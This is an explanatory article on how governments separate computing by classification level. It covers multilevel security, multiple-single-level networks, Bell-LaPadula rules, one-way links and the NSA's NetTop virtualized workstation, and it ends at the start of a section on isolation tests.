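# Separate networks for each security level and the virtualized workstations that join them on one desk

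## Classification levels and two ways to compute across them

Governments classify secrets by how much harm a leak would do, and they let people see only what their security clearance covers. Paper documents can be protected with safes, cover sheets and guards. Computers make this harder, because one machine can hold documents of every level and a program can copy any of them instantly. Defense agencies handle this in two main ways. Under multilevel security (MLS), one system holds information at several levels, serves users who are not all cleared for everything on it, and blocks each user from information they aren't cleared to see. Under multiple single level (MSL) operation, people use several computers or virtual machines side by side, each confined to one level. Most US defense systems follow the MSL pattern, largely because ordinary computers became cheap while multilevel ones stayed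 expensive and hard to trust.

### Levels, clearances and categories

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the classification levels in the United States. An official classifies information as Top Secret if a leak could do exceptionally grave damage to national security, Secret if it could do serious damage, and Confidential if it could do lesser damage. An official in real doubt about the right level has to pick the lower one. All other information is Unclassified, which designers of computer systems treat as the lowest level.

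In a single day, an analyst who follows a foreign naval port might read Unclassified newspapers and commercial shipping schedules, a Secret assessment of the warships at the pier, and a Top Secret report from a spy who works in the harbor office. The analyst's Top Secret clearance is high enough for all three, but the order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before anyone can see classified information. A need to know means that the analyst's own work calls for that particular information, so the analyst could not read a Top Secret file on a submarine program outside that work.

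Some information carries a further restriction, which agencies call a category or compartment. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a tutorial from 2005, uses an example with two levels, Secret and Top Secret, and two compartments, Ace and Bar. A label consists of a level and a set of compartments, and one label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains every compartment in the other's set. A program running at Secret Ace can read Unclassified, Secret and Secret Ace files. It cannot read Secret Bar files because it lacks the Bar compartment, or Top Secret files because its level is too low. Neither Top Secret nor Secret Ace dominates the other, so a user cleared for Top Secret without Ace may not read a Secret Ace file. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a lattice.

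The number of labels in the lattice doubles with each new compartment. Two levels and two compartments give eight labels, and two levels and ten compartments would give 2,048. Nobody could provide a separate computer for each label, so an agency that separates by machine has to decide which boundaries to enforce with separate hardware and which to leave to ordinary file permissions.

Labels also apply to parts of a document. The agency that writes a classified report has to show which portions are Unclassified and which are classified, and at what level. A Secret report may therefore contain many paragraphs that anyone could read. Conversely, a compilation of Unclassified facts can itself be classified if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone. A machine that only compares labels would miss this, so a person has to read the compilation.

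### System high and multilevel operation

In *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors* (2005), Paul Karger, an IBM researcher who had designed and supported multilevel systems for the Department of Defense, distinguishes system-high mode from multilevel mode. In system-high mode, a computer or network may hold information at several levels, but every user is cleared for the most sensitive information on it. Karger's example is the SIPR network, the department's network for Secret work. It stores material marked from Unclassified up to Secret, and every account holder must have at least a Secret clearance. In multilevel mode, some users lack clearance for some of the information, so the system itself has to keep it from them.

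The official definition of system high is stricter than this about compartments. Under the entry for *system high mode* reproduced in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each user needs clearance and formal approval for everything on the system, including every compartment, but a need to know for only some of it. A compartment therefore works like a level, because a person without approval for Ace cannot use a system-high network that holds Ace files. The entry dates from 2015 and, according to a note in it, its editors had listed the term for deletion, but it describes the arrangement discussed here.

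System-high operation requires little of the computer. Ordinary file permissions can handle need to know, and if they fail, the person who sees the wrong file is at least cleared for its level. But a file's label is weak evidence of what the file contains. A document marked Unclassified on the SIPR network has been stored among Secret files, on a machine with no reliable way to keep Secret text out of it, so somebody has to check it before it goes anywhere less protected.

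### No reading up, no writing down

A multilevel system needs exact rules for how information may flow between levels. The usual rules come from a model that David Bell and Leonard La Padula developed at the MITRE Corporation in the 1970s. The model assigns labels to subjects, which are users and the programs that run for them, and to objects, such as files. The rule against reading up bars a subject from reading an object unless the subject's clearance dominates the object's label. The rule against writing down bars a subject from writing to an object whose label is below the level at which the subject is working.

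The ban on reading up applies the rule for paper documents to computers. The ban on writing down is needed because programs do the copying, and a program can contain a Trojan horse, a hidden function that the user never chose to run. Such a function could copy secrets into a public file even though a user with a Top Secret clearance has promised not to.

Cryptosmith describes such an attack. An attacker with a low clearance writes a Confidential document containing a macro and asks a user with Top Secret clearance to open it. Opening the document is enough to start the macro. On an ordinary system, the macro runs with all the user's rights, so it can copy the user's Top Secret files into a Confidential file that belongs to the attacker. The attacker can then read their contents without opening any file classified above Confidential.

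With both rules in force, the macro fails whichever level the victim works at. If the victim opens the document while working at Top Secret, the macro can read the secrets but cannot write them into a Confidential file. If the victim drops to Confidential first, the macro can write to the attacker's file but can no longer read the secrets. No user or administrator can switch the rules off, because a Trojan horse running with an administrator's rights could then do the same.

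The second case depends on a distinction that Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, sets out formally. A user's clearance is fixed, but the user also has a current level, which can be anywhere at or below the clearance. For an ordinary subject, the two rules then come to a single chain:

level of anything it writes ≥ its current level ≥ level of anything it reads

Read from right to left, the chain shows that information can only stay at the same level or move up. This holds whatever the program does in between, so nobody has to inspect the program, which is a large advantage because inspecting every word processor is impossible.

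The chain applies only to subjects that the system does not trust. Bell and La Padula exempted trusted subjects, whose programs may write to lower levels because somebody has reason to believe they will put information only where it belongs. Real work needs such exceptions. In Karger's example, an analyst learns from a spy's report that the enemy will attack at dawn. The troops must hear about the attack at once but must not learn who the spy is. Somebody has to remove every trace of the source, freeze the text so that no program can alter it during review, and then lower its label. Karger admits that removing every trace is often very tricky, and the Bell-LaPadula rules don't help with it because the whole operation is an exception to them.

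The rules leave two other gaps. They let information flow upward, so a virus can move upward too. In 1984 Fred Cohen showed that a virus planted at the Unclassified level of a Bell-LaPadula system could spread quickly through every level above. Programs can also signal through resources that they share. If a Secret program can see how much memory is free, a Top Secret program can send it a message by changing how much memory it uses. Engineers call such a path a covert channel, and those who build multilevel systems have found it almost impossible to remove all such channels.

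### One paragraph, two ways

Small tasks show the difference between MLS and MSL. Suppose the analyst is writing a Secret report on the port and wants to add a paragraph from an Unclassified file of shipping schedules.

On a multilevel system, the analyst works at the Secret level with both files open. The system compares labels and allows the reading because Secret dominates Unclassified. The analyst copies the paragraph into the report and marks it as Unclassified, while the report as a whole stays Secret. There is only one copy of the shipping file, so if a colleague later corrects it, the analyst sees the correction. All of this depends on the system's own software making the right decision every time, even when a hostile program makes the request.

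Under MSL, the Secret computer cannot read the Unclassified file, which is on another machine on a different network. The operating system on the Secret side may not support security levels. The analyst can retype the paragraph, or somebody can carry it across on a disk, a practice known as sneakernet. An administrator can also keep a copy of the shipping file on the Secret network in case anyone wants it. Karger regards this copying as the main failing of the arrangement because it takes much more storage and every change to the original has to reach every copy, even though the networks must not be connected.

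If there are three levels and users at each level want everything they are allowed to read, the agency keeps three copies of Unclassified data, two of Secret data and one of Top Secret data. Most of the duplication falls on the least sensitive data, which is usually also the most plentiful.

In return, the MSL design needs no sophisticated software to stop a leak. A Trojan horse on the Secret machine can read anything stored there, but it cannot send the data to a lower network because no wire connects the two networks. Data can still leak when it is moved between networks, either on a disk that someone carries or through a device the agency later installs so that people no longer have to carry disks.

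Taking the same paragraph back out of the finished report is awkward under both designs. The multilevel system blocks the copy because the file is Secret, even though the paragraph was Unclassified an hour earlier, and a trusted program or a reviewer has to release it. The MSL site also needs a reviewer, and then a way to transfer the text between networks.

### Hypervisors

The separate machines of an MSL system can be virtual machines on one physical computer. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. Each has its own operating system and behaves much like a separate computer, so one can be Secret and another Unclassified.

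Hypervisors come in two types. A type 1, or bare-metal, hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, as does IBM's PR/SM, which divides a mainframe into partitions. A type 2, or hosted, hypervisor runs as a program on an ordinary operating system. NetTop, a desktop system from the National Security Agency (NSA), uses this type, with a security-hardened version of Linux as its host. Whoever takes control of a host operating system controls the hypervisor and can reach every virtual machine on top of it, so the host must also be trusted to keep the levels separate. A bare-metal hypervisor can be much smaller, but some rely on a full operating system in one privileged virtual machine to run their disks and network cards, which reintroduces much of the problem. A separation kernel goes furthest in reducing what must be trusted, as it is a very small kernel that only divides a machine into partitions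 and controls the flows between them.

Karger sorts hypervisors differently, by what they let the virtual machines share. A pure isolation hypervisor shares only processor time and memory. This is MSL in a single box, where each partition has its own disks and network connections, and the analyst's paragraph is no easier to move than before. A sharing hypervisor can offer a common file store, in which the Secret machine may read Unclassified files but not change them. This restores the convenience of MLS, but also the need to trust the software that enforces it. Karger doubted that pure isolation made sense outside expensive mainframes, since small computers were cheap enough to buy one for each level. Karger also expected desktop users to want to move data between their virtual machines almost immediately, and to be very frustrated when they could not.

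### Access and transfer between domains

A security domain is a set of systems run under one policy, usually one network at one level. The approved products that connect such domains are called cross-domain solutions, and NIST's *cross domain solution* covers two jobs, access and transfer. The Committee on National Security Systems, the federal body whose glossary sets many of these terms, describes an access solution as reaching several domains from a single device. The analyst sees the Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks in three windows on one screen but still cannot move the shipping paragraph from one window to another. A transfer solution moves the paragraph after checking it against rules about what may cross. A multilevel solution also relies on trusted labels and a mandatory policy, according to NIST's *multi-level cross domain solution*. In effect, it is a multilevel system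 placed at the border between single-level ones.

Even upward-only transfers are difficult, because most network protocols rely on acknowledgments from the receiver, and an acknowledgment from a Secret machine to an Unclassified one is a message going down. A strictly one-way link cannot carry acknowledgments, so the sender cannot learn that the receiver is busy or that a file arrived damaged. As Karger explains, a trusted device in the middle therefore has to accept everything, check it for errors and perhaps store hours or days of traffic. Ordinary file-transfer software does not work over such a link.

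The NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* oversees these products for the US government and keeps a list of the ones that meet its requirements. Getting onto the list is slow. *X-ARBITOR*, a transfer product from the Air Force Research Laboratory, went through months of laboratory security assessment before the office listed it for moving data at Top Secret and below. The NSA's role has recently become more formal. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported in June that the president had signed a policy re-establishing the Committee on National Security Systems and making the NSA's director the national manager for such systems.

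### Assurance

Each of these designs has a component that must not fail, whether a multilevel operating system, a hypervisor or a transfer device. Assurance is the strength of the evidence that the component enforces its security policy. It is separate from the number of security features, so a product can offer every feature in this section with hardly any evidence that they work.

The usual scale comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, and runs from EAL1 to EAL7. Karger counts anything below EAL4 as low assurance, EAL4 and EAL5 as medium (some people would count EAL4 as low), and EAL6 and above as high. Testing can't prove that a program has no bugs, so at the highest levels evaluators also want a formal statement of the policy and mathematical arguments that the design obeys it. This extra work is expensive. Cryptosmith mentions one project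 in which it reportedly took 26 percent of the development labor hours, and the delay may hurt a vendor more than the wages.

Older US guidance tied the operating modes to this kind of scale. In Karger's rough translation, system-high systems were typically evaluated at EAL4 or below, while true multilevel operation required EAL6 or higher. This difference accounts for much of MSL's appeal, because an agency can run ordinary commercial software on each network and limit the more demanding evaluation to the few components that join them.

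An evaluation also covers only the configuration the evaluators examined. PR/SM received its EAL5 certificate as a pure isolation hypervisor, with sharing between partitions forbidden. PR/SM has some limited sharing features, but the certificate does not cover a system with them switched on.

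## One computer and one network for each level

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has a main network for each of three levels. NIPRNet carries Unclassified traffic and gives users a guarded route to the public internet. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret intelligence, including material in compartments. Each network has its own cabling, servers, administrators and desktop computers, so an analyst who needs all three has three computers. Karger mentions DoD users who had fitted four or five into their offices. US Central Command, which also needed access to coalition networks, ran short of space and power for the equipment.

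The three networks started out different. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, JWICS began in the 1990s as a video link between the headquarters of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Pentagon. It now has hundreds of thousands of users and carries email and many other kinds of data. Some users do nearly everything on it. MilitarySpot reported that Suzanne White, a DIA official, told a conference people were using JWICS as "the daily system" rather than switching between it and SIPRNet. This is easier for them, but anything they write on JWICS needs a review before it can go to a reader on a lower network.

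### What the networks cost

Every network needs its own routine administration, including the cards people use to log in. NIPRNet users have the department's ordinary identity card. Since December 2012 SIPRNet users have needed a second smartcard, called a token, with its own ordering system and stock. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Accountability of Public Key Infrastructure Tokens* (2023) reports that testers found about 143,000 SIPRNet tokens, worth $1.4 million, in a manufacturer's vault, and that the offices in charge could not tell which parts of the department owned them. The Army had ordered 90,000 tokens of one type, taken delivery of 40,000, and later bought more without using up the rest. The tokens were blank, so they posed no security risk, and the program office tightened its procedures in 2022. At about $10 a token the sum is trivial for the Pentagon, but separate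 networks also duplicate servers, software updates and help desks.

Official spending totals are hard to use because they aren't broken down by security level. In July 2016 GAO, the office that audits federal programs for the US Congress, reported that the DoD planned to spend more than $38 billion on information technology in fiscal 2017 to support thousands of networks and millions of computers and other devices. Federal News Network estimated that there were 15,000 networks, which the Joint Information Environment project was supposed to unify. As part of that project, the DoD was replacing about 1,000 sets of network security equipment with 48 standard ones at 25 locations, according to GAO.

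Most of those 15,000 networks cannot have resulted from classification, since there are only a few levels. Many military organizations had built their own networks. The $38 billion is therefore not an estimate of the cost of separating networks by level. Neither is an older figure from Department of Defense auditors, who in 1990 put the program costs of the Defense Data Network at $1.039 billion for fiscal 1982 through 1992. That network already had an unclassified and a classified segment, and the audit examined only the unclassified one.

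Even less information is available about JWICS. Federal Times' *DIA awards contract to modernize secretive IT network to unnamed firm* (2022) reported on a modernization contract that officials called the largest investment ever made in the network. The DIA Inspector General then audited the agency's management of JWICS and the modernization plan, but the public summary, *Audit of DIA's Modernization of the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System* (2023), gives only the objective and says that the results are in a classified report.

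### Cheap computers and a small market

Multilevel systems first appealed to defense agencies because computers were expensive. Cryptosmith cites a 1974 claim that they could save the US Air Force alone $100 million a year, since people at different levels could share machines. Over the next two decades, computers became so cheap that two on every desk cost less than a multilevel product where users worked at only a couple of levels.

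Nobody seems to have planned a separate network for each security level. Offices were buying desktop computers and connecting them as businesses did, and existing security rules kept each cluster of machines at one level. Cryptosmith says the separate networks were at first a temporary way to avoid the multilevel security (MLS) problem. Intelligence agencies were slower to adopt them because they handled so many combinations of compartments that a network for each was impossible. They continued to buy multilevel products and label their network traffic.

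Software mattered as much as price. People wanted Microsoft Windows and the programs that ran on it. Windows has never enforced multilevel security, but it doesn't have to on a single-level network. In *NetTop Eight Years Later*, their 2008 account of their research at the NSA, Meushaw and Simard recall that even the national security agencies could not resist the features and savings of commercial machines, despite the warnings in numerous assessments about the harm to security.

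The government had hoped that vendors would add multilevel security to their ordinary products. In 1983 it published the Orange Book, a set of evaluation criteria that preceded the Common Criteria. The lowest classes, C1 and C2, covered ordinary file permissions. B1 added labels and mandatory rules, and B2, B3 and A1 required much better evidence that systems enforced those rules. The officials behind the book expected vendors to start at C2, move quickly to B1, which they called "training wheels", and then move to the higher classes.

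Few vendors reached the higher security ratings. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, only 15 of them at B2 or above. Those 15 include repeat evaluations, so the number of distinct products was even smaller. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security product in 1990 for lack of customers. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consulting firm rather than keep marketing it. Commercial customers didn't need mandatory controls and wouldn't use them, so a vendor had to recover the whole expense from a few government buyers.

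A larger market might not have been enough. Lipner also points to the Military Message Experiment, in which the Naval Research Laboratory tested a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model for email at several levels and found it almost unusable. Exceptions for trusted programs could make such systems workable, but every exception weakened the security guarantee that was the reason for buying them. With separate networks, vendors avoided this problem, but the people who had to move data between the networks still faced it.

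The NSA was responsible for protecting these systems, and its research bulletin *Tech Trend Notes* (2000) admitted that the government's buying power had not been enough to get the industry's attention. Technology had once flowed from government to offices and homes, but by then it mostly flowed the other way.

### MISSI and Fortezza

Through its Multilevel Information Systems Security Initiative (MISSI), the NSA had tried to put a layer of high-assurance protection over commercial computer products that people already wanted. The best-known part was Fortezza, an encryption card the size of a credit card. A user put the card into a reader on the PC and typed a PIN, and the card could then encrypt messages and prove who had sent them. Nextgov's *NSA expands Fortezza* (1997) reported plans to use the card on 2 million DoD computers as part of the Defense Message System, the replacement for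 AUTODIN, the department's aging network for official messages.

Users objected before the system was running. Route Fifty's *DMS is facing revolt by its intended users* (1996) reported that logging on with the card took 5 to 10 seconds, and that checking and decrypting a medium-length message could take another 10. The computer also logged users off after a few minutes of inactivity, so some would have to log on again dozens of times a day. These delays would have been tolerable for the occasional classified message, but the rules applied to all messages, and about 90 percent of the department's email was routine and unclassified. One military official received about one AUTODIN message and at least 100 emails a day. At 10 seconds each, the emails alone would have kept that official waiting about 17 minutes a day.

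The cards were also expensive. Government Executive's *World-Class E-Mail System is Hitting Snags at DoD* (1998) reported that they cost about $50 each, or $100 million for 2 million users, not including the card readers and software the services also had to buy. By then the department had cut the number of users it had to connect by the end of 1999 from 2 million to 360,000, roughly the people who already depended on AUTODIN. It had also stopped requiring the card for nonsensitive messages. The NSA, which had once insisted on hardware, began to allow software versions, hoping to attract more users. Nextgov's *NSA to declassify two security algorithms* (1998) reported that the agency declassified Fortezza's algorithms to allow these versions, reasoning that software exposes an algorithm whenever it runs.

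Meushaw and Simard conclude that MISSI failed on the desktop because of cost, convenience and interoperability. Their explanation is fair but incomplete, because MISSI had already given up much of its plan for multilevel security. In July 1996 its chief, Nicholas Piazzola, said that the program could offer two levels, Secret and Unclassified, and that the technology to span everything from Top Secret to the internet was "just not there". IEEE (1996), the engineering society, published his remarks in a security newsletter.

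Fortezza could not have replaced separate networks even if it had been popular. Doctrine from NSTISSC, the forerunner of the Committee on National Security Systems, allowed a special version of the card to protect classified information only as a second layer, on a network already secured by approved encryptors, protected cabling or complete enclosure in a secure area. The card also did not protect the PC it was plugged into. Once the card had decrypted a Secret message, any program on the PC, including a Trojan horse, could read the text.

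### Periods processing

An agency could also use one computer and change its level during the day, a practice known as periods processing. The user finishes the Secret work, removes or cleans any part of the machine that might still hold Secret data, unplugs it from the Secret network, and restarts it on the Unclassified one. The computer handles only one level at a time, so its operating system doesn't need to separate data by level.

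The practice goes back to when a second computer was very expensive. Security officers worried about Top Secret data left in memory or on the hard drive. According to Cryptosmith, some sites bought a separate machine for highly classified work to avoid that risk.

Moving a computer to a higher level is fairly safe because it has no secrets from the lower session to leak, but the reverse is riskier. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a DoD checklist, calls for purging a classified drive before anyone uses it at a lower level, so thoroughly that no known laboratory attack could recover the data. An earlier version on ATO Pathways, a site that republishes such rules, warned that overwriting the drive with software was not enough. Route Fifty's *What's required to overwrite classified data* (2010) explained that the rules for defense contractors likewise did not authorize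 overwriting as a way to release hardware for lower-level use.

Nobody can do that between two meetings, so in practice a user needs a removable drive for each level and has to swap drives and restart. This saves a computer, but every level still needs its own cabling and servers. The user can also see only one level at a time. The analyst could not keep the Unclassified shipping schedules open beside the Secret report, and an urgent Secret message would go unread until the analyst switched back to the Secret drive. Once a second computer was cheap, few offices had a reason to swap drives.

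Periods processing is still used where switches between levels are rare or the machine stores little. The NIST control reproduced in Tenable's *Periods Processing* covers systems that explicitly change from one classification level to another, and lets each organization define its own procedures for keeping data from leaking between them. A DoD rule on ATO Pathways applies the method to videoconferencing units that serve several networks, which must be cleared of all information from one network before they join the next. The method suits a conference much better than a day of desk work because a conference has a clear end.

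### Copies that drift apart

Analysts with a separate computer for each level still need information from lower levels. Karger objects to keeping a copy of that information on every higher network, partly because of the storage required and partly because the copies must be synchronized. The synchronization problem is harder to solve by spending money.

If a colleague corrects the shipping schedule on the Unclassified network on Monday, but an administrator carries updates to the Secret network only on Fridays, the Secret analyst works from the old schedule for four days without any sign that it is wrong. If another administrator updates the Top Secret network on a different day, the three copies can differ. Administrators also need to carry over deletions, or a file that its owner has withdrawn will remain on the higher networks.

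Corrections made on the higher network cause more trouble. If the Secret analyst fixes a mistake in the local copy, the fix cannot go down to the original without a review, and the next Friday's update may overwrite it with the old mistake. To avoid this, users on the higher network have to treat their copy as read-only and keep their notes in a separate file.

The extra storage is easy to calculate in a simple case. Say there are L levels in a single order, with the same amount of original data at each, and every network keeps a full copy of everything below it. If the original data amounts to D in total, each level creates D/L. The lowest network stores one such share, the next stores two, and the highest stores all L of them. Adding these up gives:

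total storage = (D/L) × (1 + 2 + … + L) = D × (L + 1)/2

For three levels the multiplier is 2, so 30 terabytes (TB) of original data take up 60 TB.

| Network | Original data | Copies from below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 10 TB | 0 TB | 10 TB |
| Secret | 10 TB | 10 TB | 20 TB |
| Top Secret | 10 TB | 20 TB | 30 TB |
| All three | 30 TB | 30 TB | 60 TB |

A multilevel system with one shared store would need only the original 30 TB. The comparison leaves out backups, which both designs need, and compartments, which can't be ranked in a single order.

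The assumption of equal amounts understates the storage that separate networks need, because the lowest level usually has the most data and needs the most copies. If the same 30 TB consisted of 24 TB of Unclassified data, 4 TB of Secret and 2 TB of Top Secret, the three networks would store 24, 28 and 30 TB, or 82 TB in all. The assumption that everything is copied upward overstates the storage, because most analysts need only a small part of the data below their level. If the higher networks copied only a tenth of it, the equal case would need 33 TB instead of 60. But somebody would have to choose that tenth in advance, and an analyst who needed a file outside it would have to ask for it and wait.

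Disks are now cheap enough that many organizations could afford to store the copies. The work of keeping those copies current has not fallen as much, so agencies looked for a connection between the networks that could replace the administrator's weekly updates.

### One-way links

An ordinary network connection cannot safely carry data from an Unclassified sender up to a Secret receiver, because the receiver would have to send acknowledgments back down. The Secret machine controls when these go out and what they contain. A Trojan horse on that machine could delay some acknowledgments and not others, and a partner on the Unclassified side could read the pattern as ones and zeros. Karger argues that the ban on such acknowledgments follows from the basic rule against writing down and applies even at medium assurance, where evaluators do not yet look for covert channels. System-high networks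 can therefore connect usefully only to networks at exactly the same level.

The simplest remedy is a fiber-optic link that physically carries data in only one direction. Normal fiber-optic equipment can both send and receive, but this link has only a transmitter on the low side and only a receiver on the high side. Cryptosmith notes that such a link cannot leak data downward, whatever software runs at either end.

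To make up for the missing acknowledgments, Karger would put a trusted device between the sender and receiver. The device would need a lot of storage. At one gigabit per second, 10.8 TB would accumulate if the receiver were down for a day. Karger would also use a separate device for each pair of levels to minimize what a fault in one exposes, so three levels would need three devices.

One-way devices were on sale by 2005. Karger lists products from BAE Systems, Compucat and Tenix, all evaluated in Australia, and finds them very limited. They moved files with their own protocols. Tenix also offered one-way cut and paste, which would have let the analyst copy the shipping paragraph up into the Secret report, but only if both machines ran Windows. The Naval Research Laboratory's NRL Pump instead used trusted software to return acknowledgments to the low side, so the sender could tell when to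 slow down. But this made the barrier depend on software again, and Cryptosmith points out that the Pump could be no more trustworthy than the operating system beneath it.

Karger thought this effort was misplaced. If an agency has to build a highly trusted device with a huge protected buffer, it could build the common file store of a sharing hypervisor for about the same cost and complexity, and do without the copies. He argued from theory, without measurements of either design, and left out one advantage of the bare fiber link. When that link fails, data is lost, but a fault in a shared file store could leak secrets. An agency that cares more about leaks than about stale copies has good reason to prefer the fiber.

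One-way links don't help with traffic in the other direction, so sites installed transfer devices called downgrading guards, in which a person or a program checks the data. Human reviewers struggled because word processors can keep deleted text inside a file, and a hostile program can hide data in an innocent-looking picture. Reviewers also got bored. Cryptosmith reports that military security officers described operators who ended up approving everything without reading it, partly to keep the messages moving.

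## NetTop: several virtual machines on one desk

One-way links and guards carried data between networks but left a row of computers on each analyst's desk. In the summer of 1999, the NSA's Advisory Board gave the agency's security researchers a year to find a way to use ordinary commercial computers safely for sensitive work. They came up with NetTop, a workstation that runs several virtual machines and can connect each one to a different network. By 2008, US intelligence agencies were using several thousand NetTop workstations every day. But the first approval for classified use took more than three and a half years and covered only the separation of Top Secret from Secret.

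### The challenge and the prototype

The board had concluded that the government needed commercial products but could not persuade their makers to secure them. The researchers explained in the NSA's research bulletin in 2000 that users were to see Windows and their usual programs. Any government-made parts would preferably be plug-ins, so that removing them left a normal commercial machine. The researchers therefore assumed Windows might be hostile and looked for a way to limit what it could do, rather than trying to fix it.

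NetTop's designers started with remote access. The agency already had a system in which a laptop with a special encrypting modem dialed into a secure computer, and many customers wanted a similar service over the internet. This usually required a workstation, a separate encryptor and a filtering router, which blocks unwanted traffic. Because this equipment was expensive and awkward to travel with, NetTop ran all three as virtual machines on one laptop.

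The hypervisor came from VMware, a young company that had grown out of government-funded research at Stanford University. It was hosted, meaning it ran on top of an ordinary operating system, at first Red Hat Linux 6.2. The researchers preferred a hosted hypervisor because the host operating system is updated to support new PC hardware, while the builders of a bare-metal hypervisor would have had to add that support themselves.

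VMware could also create virtual Ethernet hubs, which connect virtual machines in the way that cables and a hub connect real ones. The researchers used two of them to put the machines in a line:

Windows NT → virtual hub → encryptor → virtual hub → filtering router → internet

The encryptor and the router both ran Linux. The encryptor used IPSec, a standard for encrypting network traffic packet by packet. The whole system ran on a laptop with a 500 MHz processor and 384 MB of memory, and it kept up with a cable modem. A later version added another Windows machine, attached directly to the router, for browsing the internet. The team showed the prototype to the board on July 13, 2000, two months ahead of the deadline. Meushaw and Simard recall that the board broke into applause.

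### Why Windows could not bypass the encryptor

Encryption software that runs inside Windows is only as trustworthy as Windows. If a traveling analyst opens a document that contains a Trojan horse, the Trojan horse can defeat IPSec software running inside Windows in two ways. It can take control of Windows and tamper with the encryption, or it can bypass the IPSec software and send unencrypted packets directly to the part of Windows that drives the network card.

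In NetTop, the Windows virtual machine had no direct connection to the outside. Its virtual hub linked it only to the encryptor, a separate virtual machine with its own operating system. Even a Trojan horse with full control of Windows could send packets only to the encryptor, which encrypted them before passing them on. The Trojan horse could attack the encryption software only through that network connection.

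Despite this protection, the Trojan horse could still misuse anything the analyst could reach inside the secure network. It could also signal to an outsider by varying when it sent packets, because encryption doesn't hide their timing. The biggest limit was that the protection depended on Windows staying inside its virtual machine. A program that broke out into the Linux host could use the real network card and bypass the encryptor.

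The researchers added defenses against theft, malfunction and partial break-ins. The host encrypted the entire hard disk, and no virtual machine could turn this off. The encryptor and the router could discard all changes to their disks when they shut down, so an attacker who broke into one of them would have to repeat the attack after every restart. In what the researchers called a dead-man switch, a small separate computer kept pinging the encryptor and cut the internet connection if it got no reply.

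A ping only shows that a machine is running, so the encryptor could answer it while failing to encrypt. The researchers suggested more demanding tests for later versions. *Device for and method of secure computing using virtual machines*, the NSA's patent on the design by Meushaw, Schneider and colleagues, allows the checker to be another virtual machine but describes a stand-alone device as more secure, since it does not depend on the machines it checks. The BIOS, the software that starts a PC before its operating system loads, remained a weakness, and the NSA was still working on a trusted version.

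### A more secure host

Because a break-in on the host would expose every virtual machine, the researchers replaced ordinary Linux with Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a version the NSA had developed and first released in December 2000. On ordinary Linux, a file's owner decides who may use it. SELinux instead labels every running program and file, and enforces a central policy that lists which programs may use which files (Wanner, 2004, *NetTop for Data Privacy through Secure Desktops*). A file's owner cannot override this policy.

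An SELinux policy can give NetTop another barrier. If a hostile program breaks out of the Secret virtual machine, it first gains control of a host process. A well-written policy confines that process to the Secret machine's files, so the program still cannot open the Top Secret machine's disk. But SELinux enforces the policy from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker who takes over the kernel gets past this barrier too.

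The researchers also left attackers little to exploit on the host, which had no user accounts, ran no application except VMware, and could not be reached from any network. Wanner, a security practitioner, recommended not even giving the host an IP address.

Lemos (2001), in *NSA attempting to design crack-proof computer*, quoted Fred Cohen, an outside expert whose work had shown how viruses spread to higher levels in a Bell-LaPadula system. Cohen said that NetTop made sense but that VMware did not yet have the assurance it needed. He approved of Linux as the host because the NSA could read its source code, unlike that of Windows NT. The NSA would also be unable to read the code of VMware's proprietary hypervisor unless the company gave it access.

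### One computer for several networks

Many offices already had separate wiring for each level, so the researchers designed a simpler layout for them with two Windows virtual machines and two network cards. Each virtual machine uses its own card and has no connection to the other. The layout needs no encryptors because traffic from the two networks never shares a wire. The user sees both Windows desktops on the same screen, each in its own window.

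NetTop, short for a network on a desktop, kept each virtual machine to one security level. People sometimes confused this design with multilevel security, so Meushaw and Simard coined the term "multiple single level" for it. The design also simplified the encryptors, since each handled keys for only one level.

The layout removed less duplication than one might expect from seeing a single computer on the desk. The table compares three ways of giving an analyst Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret access. The last row follows the patent's design, in which each classified virtual machine has its own encryptor and all traffic passes through a shared router.

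| Arrangement | Computers on the desk | Copies of Windows | Supporting virtual machines | Networks wired to the desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| NetTop with a network card for each level | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| NetTop with encrypted traffic on one network | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In all three arrangements, administrators have to update three copies of Windows, and each level keeps its own servers and copies of lower-level files. Sharing one network saves wiring, but the encryption has to be strong enough to protect Top Secret traffic on a network that less trusted people use.

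NetTop was also slower than a dedicated PC. Washington Technology's *Virtual vaults* (2002) reported that in an Air Force officer's comparison, Windows NT ran at about 80 percent of its normal speed. The researchers had noticed only a slight slowdown with one virtual machine and a more serious one as they added others, though adding memory could reduce the slowdown.

### The Regrade Server

Users needed to move data between networks to do their daily work. VMware already had a clipboard for copying text from one virtual machine to another, but it lacked the safeguards that classified work required. The researchers instead proposed a Regrade Server, a trusted network service that would handle every copy between levels.

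Suppose the analyst wants to copy the paragraph about shipping schedules from the Unclassified virtual machine into the Secret one. The request goes to the server, which sends back a challenge that only the analyst's personal token can answer. This prevents a hostile copy of Windows from requesting transfers without the user. The server then checks whether its policy lets this analyst move text between these levels, removes any hidden content it can recognize, records the transfer in a log and delivers the paragraph to the Secret machine. In the patent's example policy, data may move to a more sensitive machine but not to a less sensitive one.

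A token can show that the analyst approved a transfer, but not that Windows sent the text the analyst saw on the screen. If Windows sent something else, it might let malicious software into the Secret machine on a copy going up. It could also leak a secret on a copy going down, so a token could not replace a reviewer.

### Two attempts to break the isolation

The researchers thought it should be enough to show that NetTop was as secure as the separate machines it replaced. That depended on whether VMware and the host kept the virtual machines apart, and the NSA commissioned two studies to find out.

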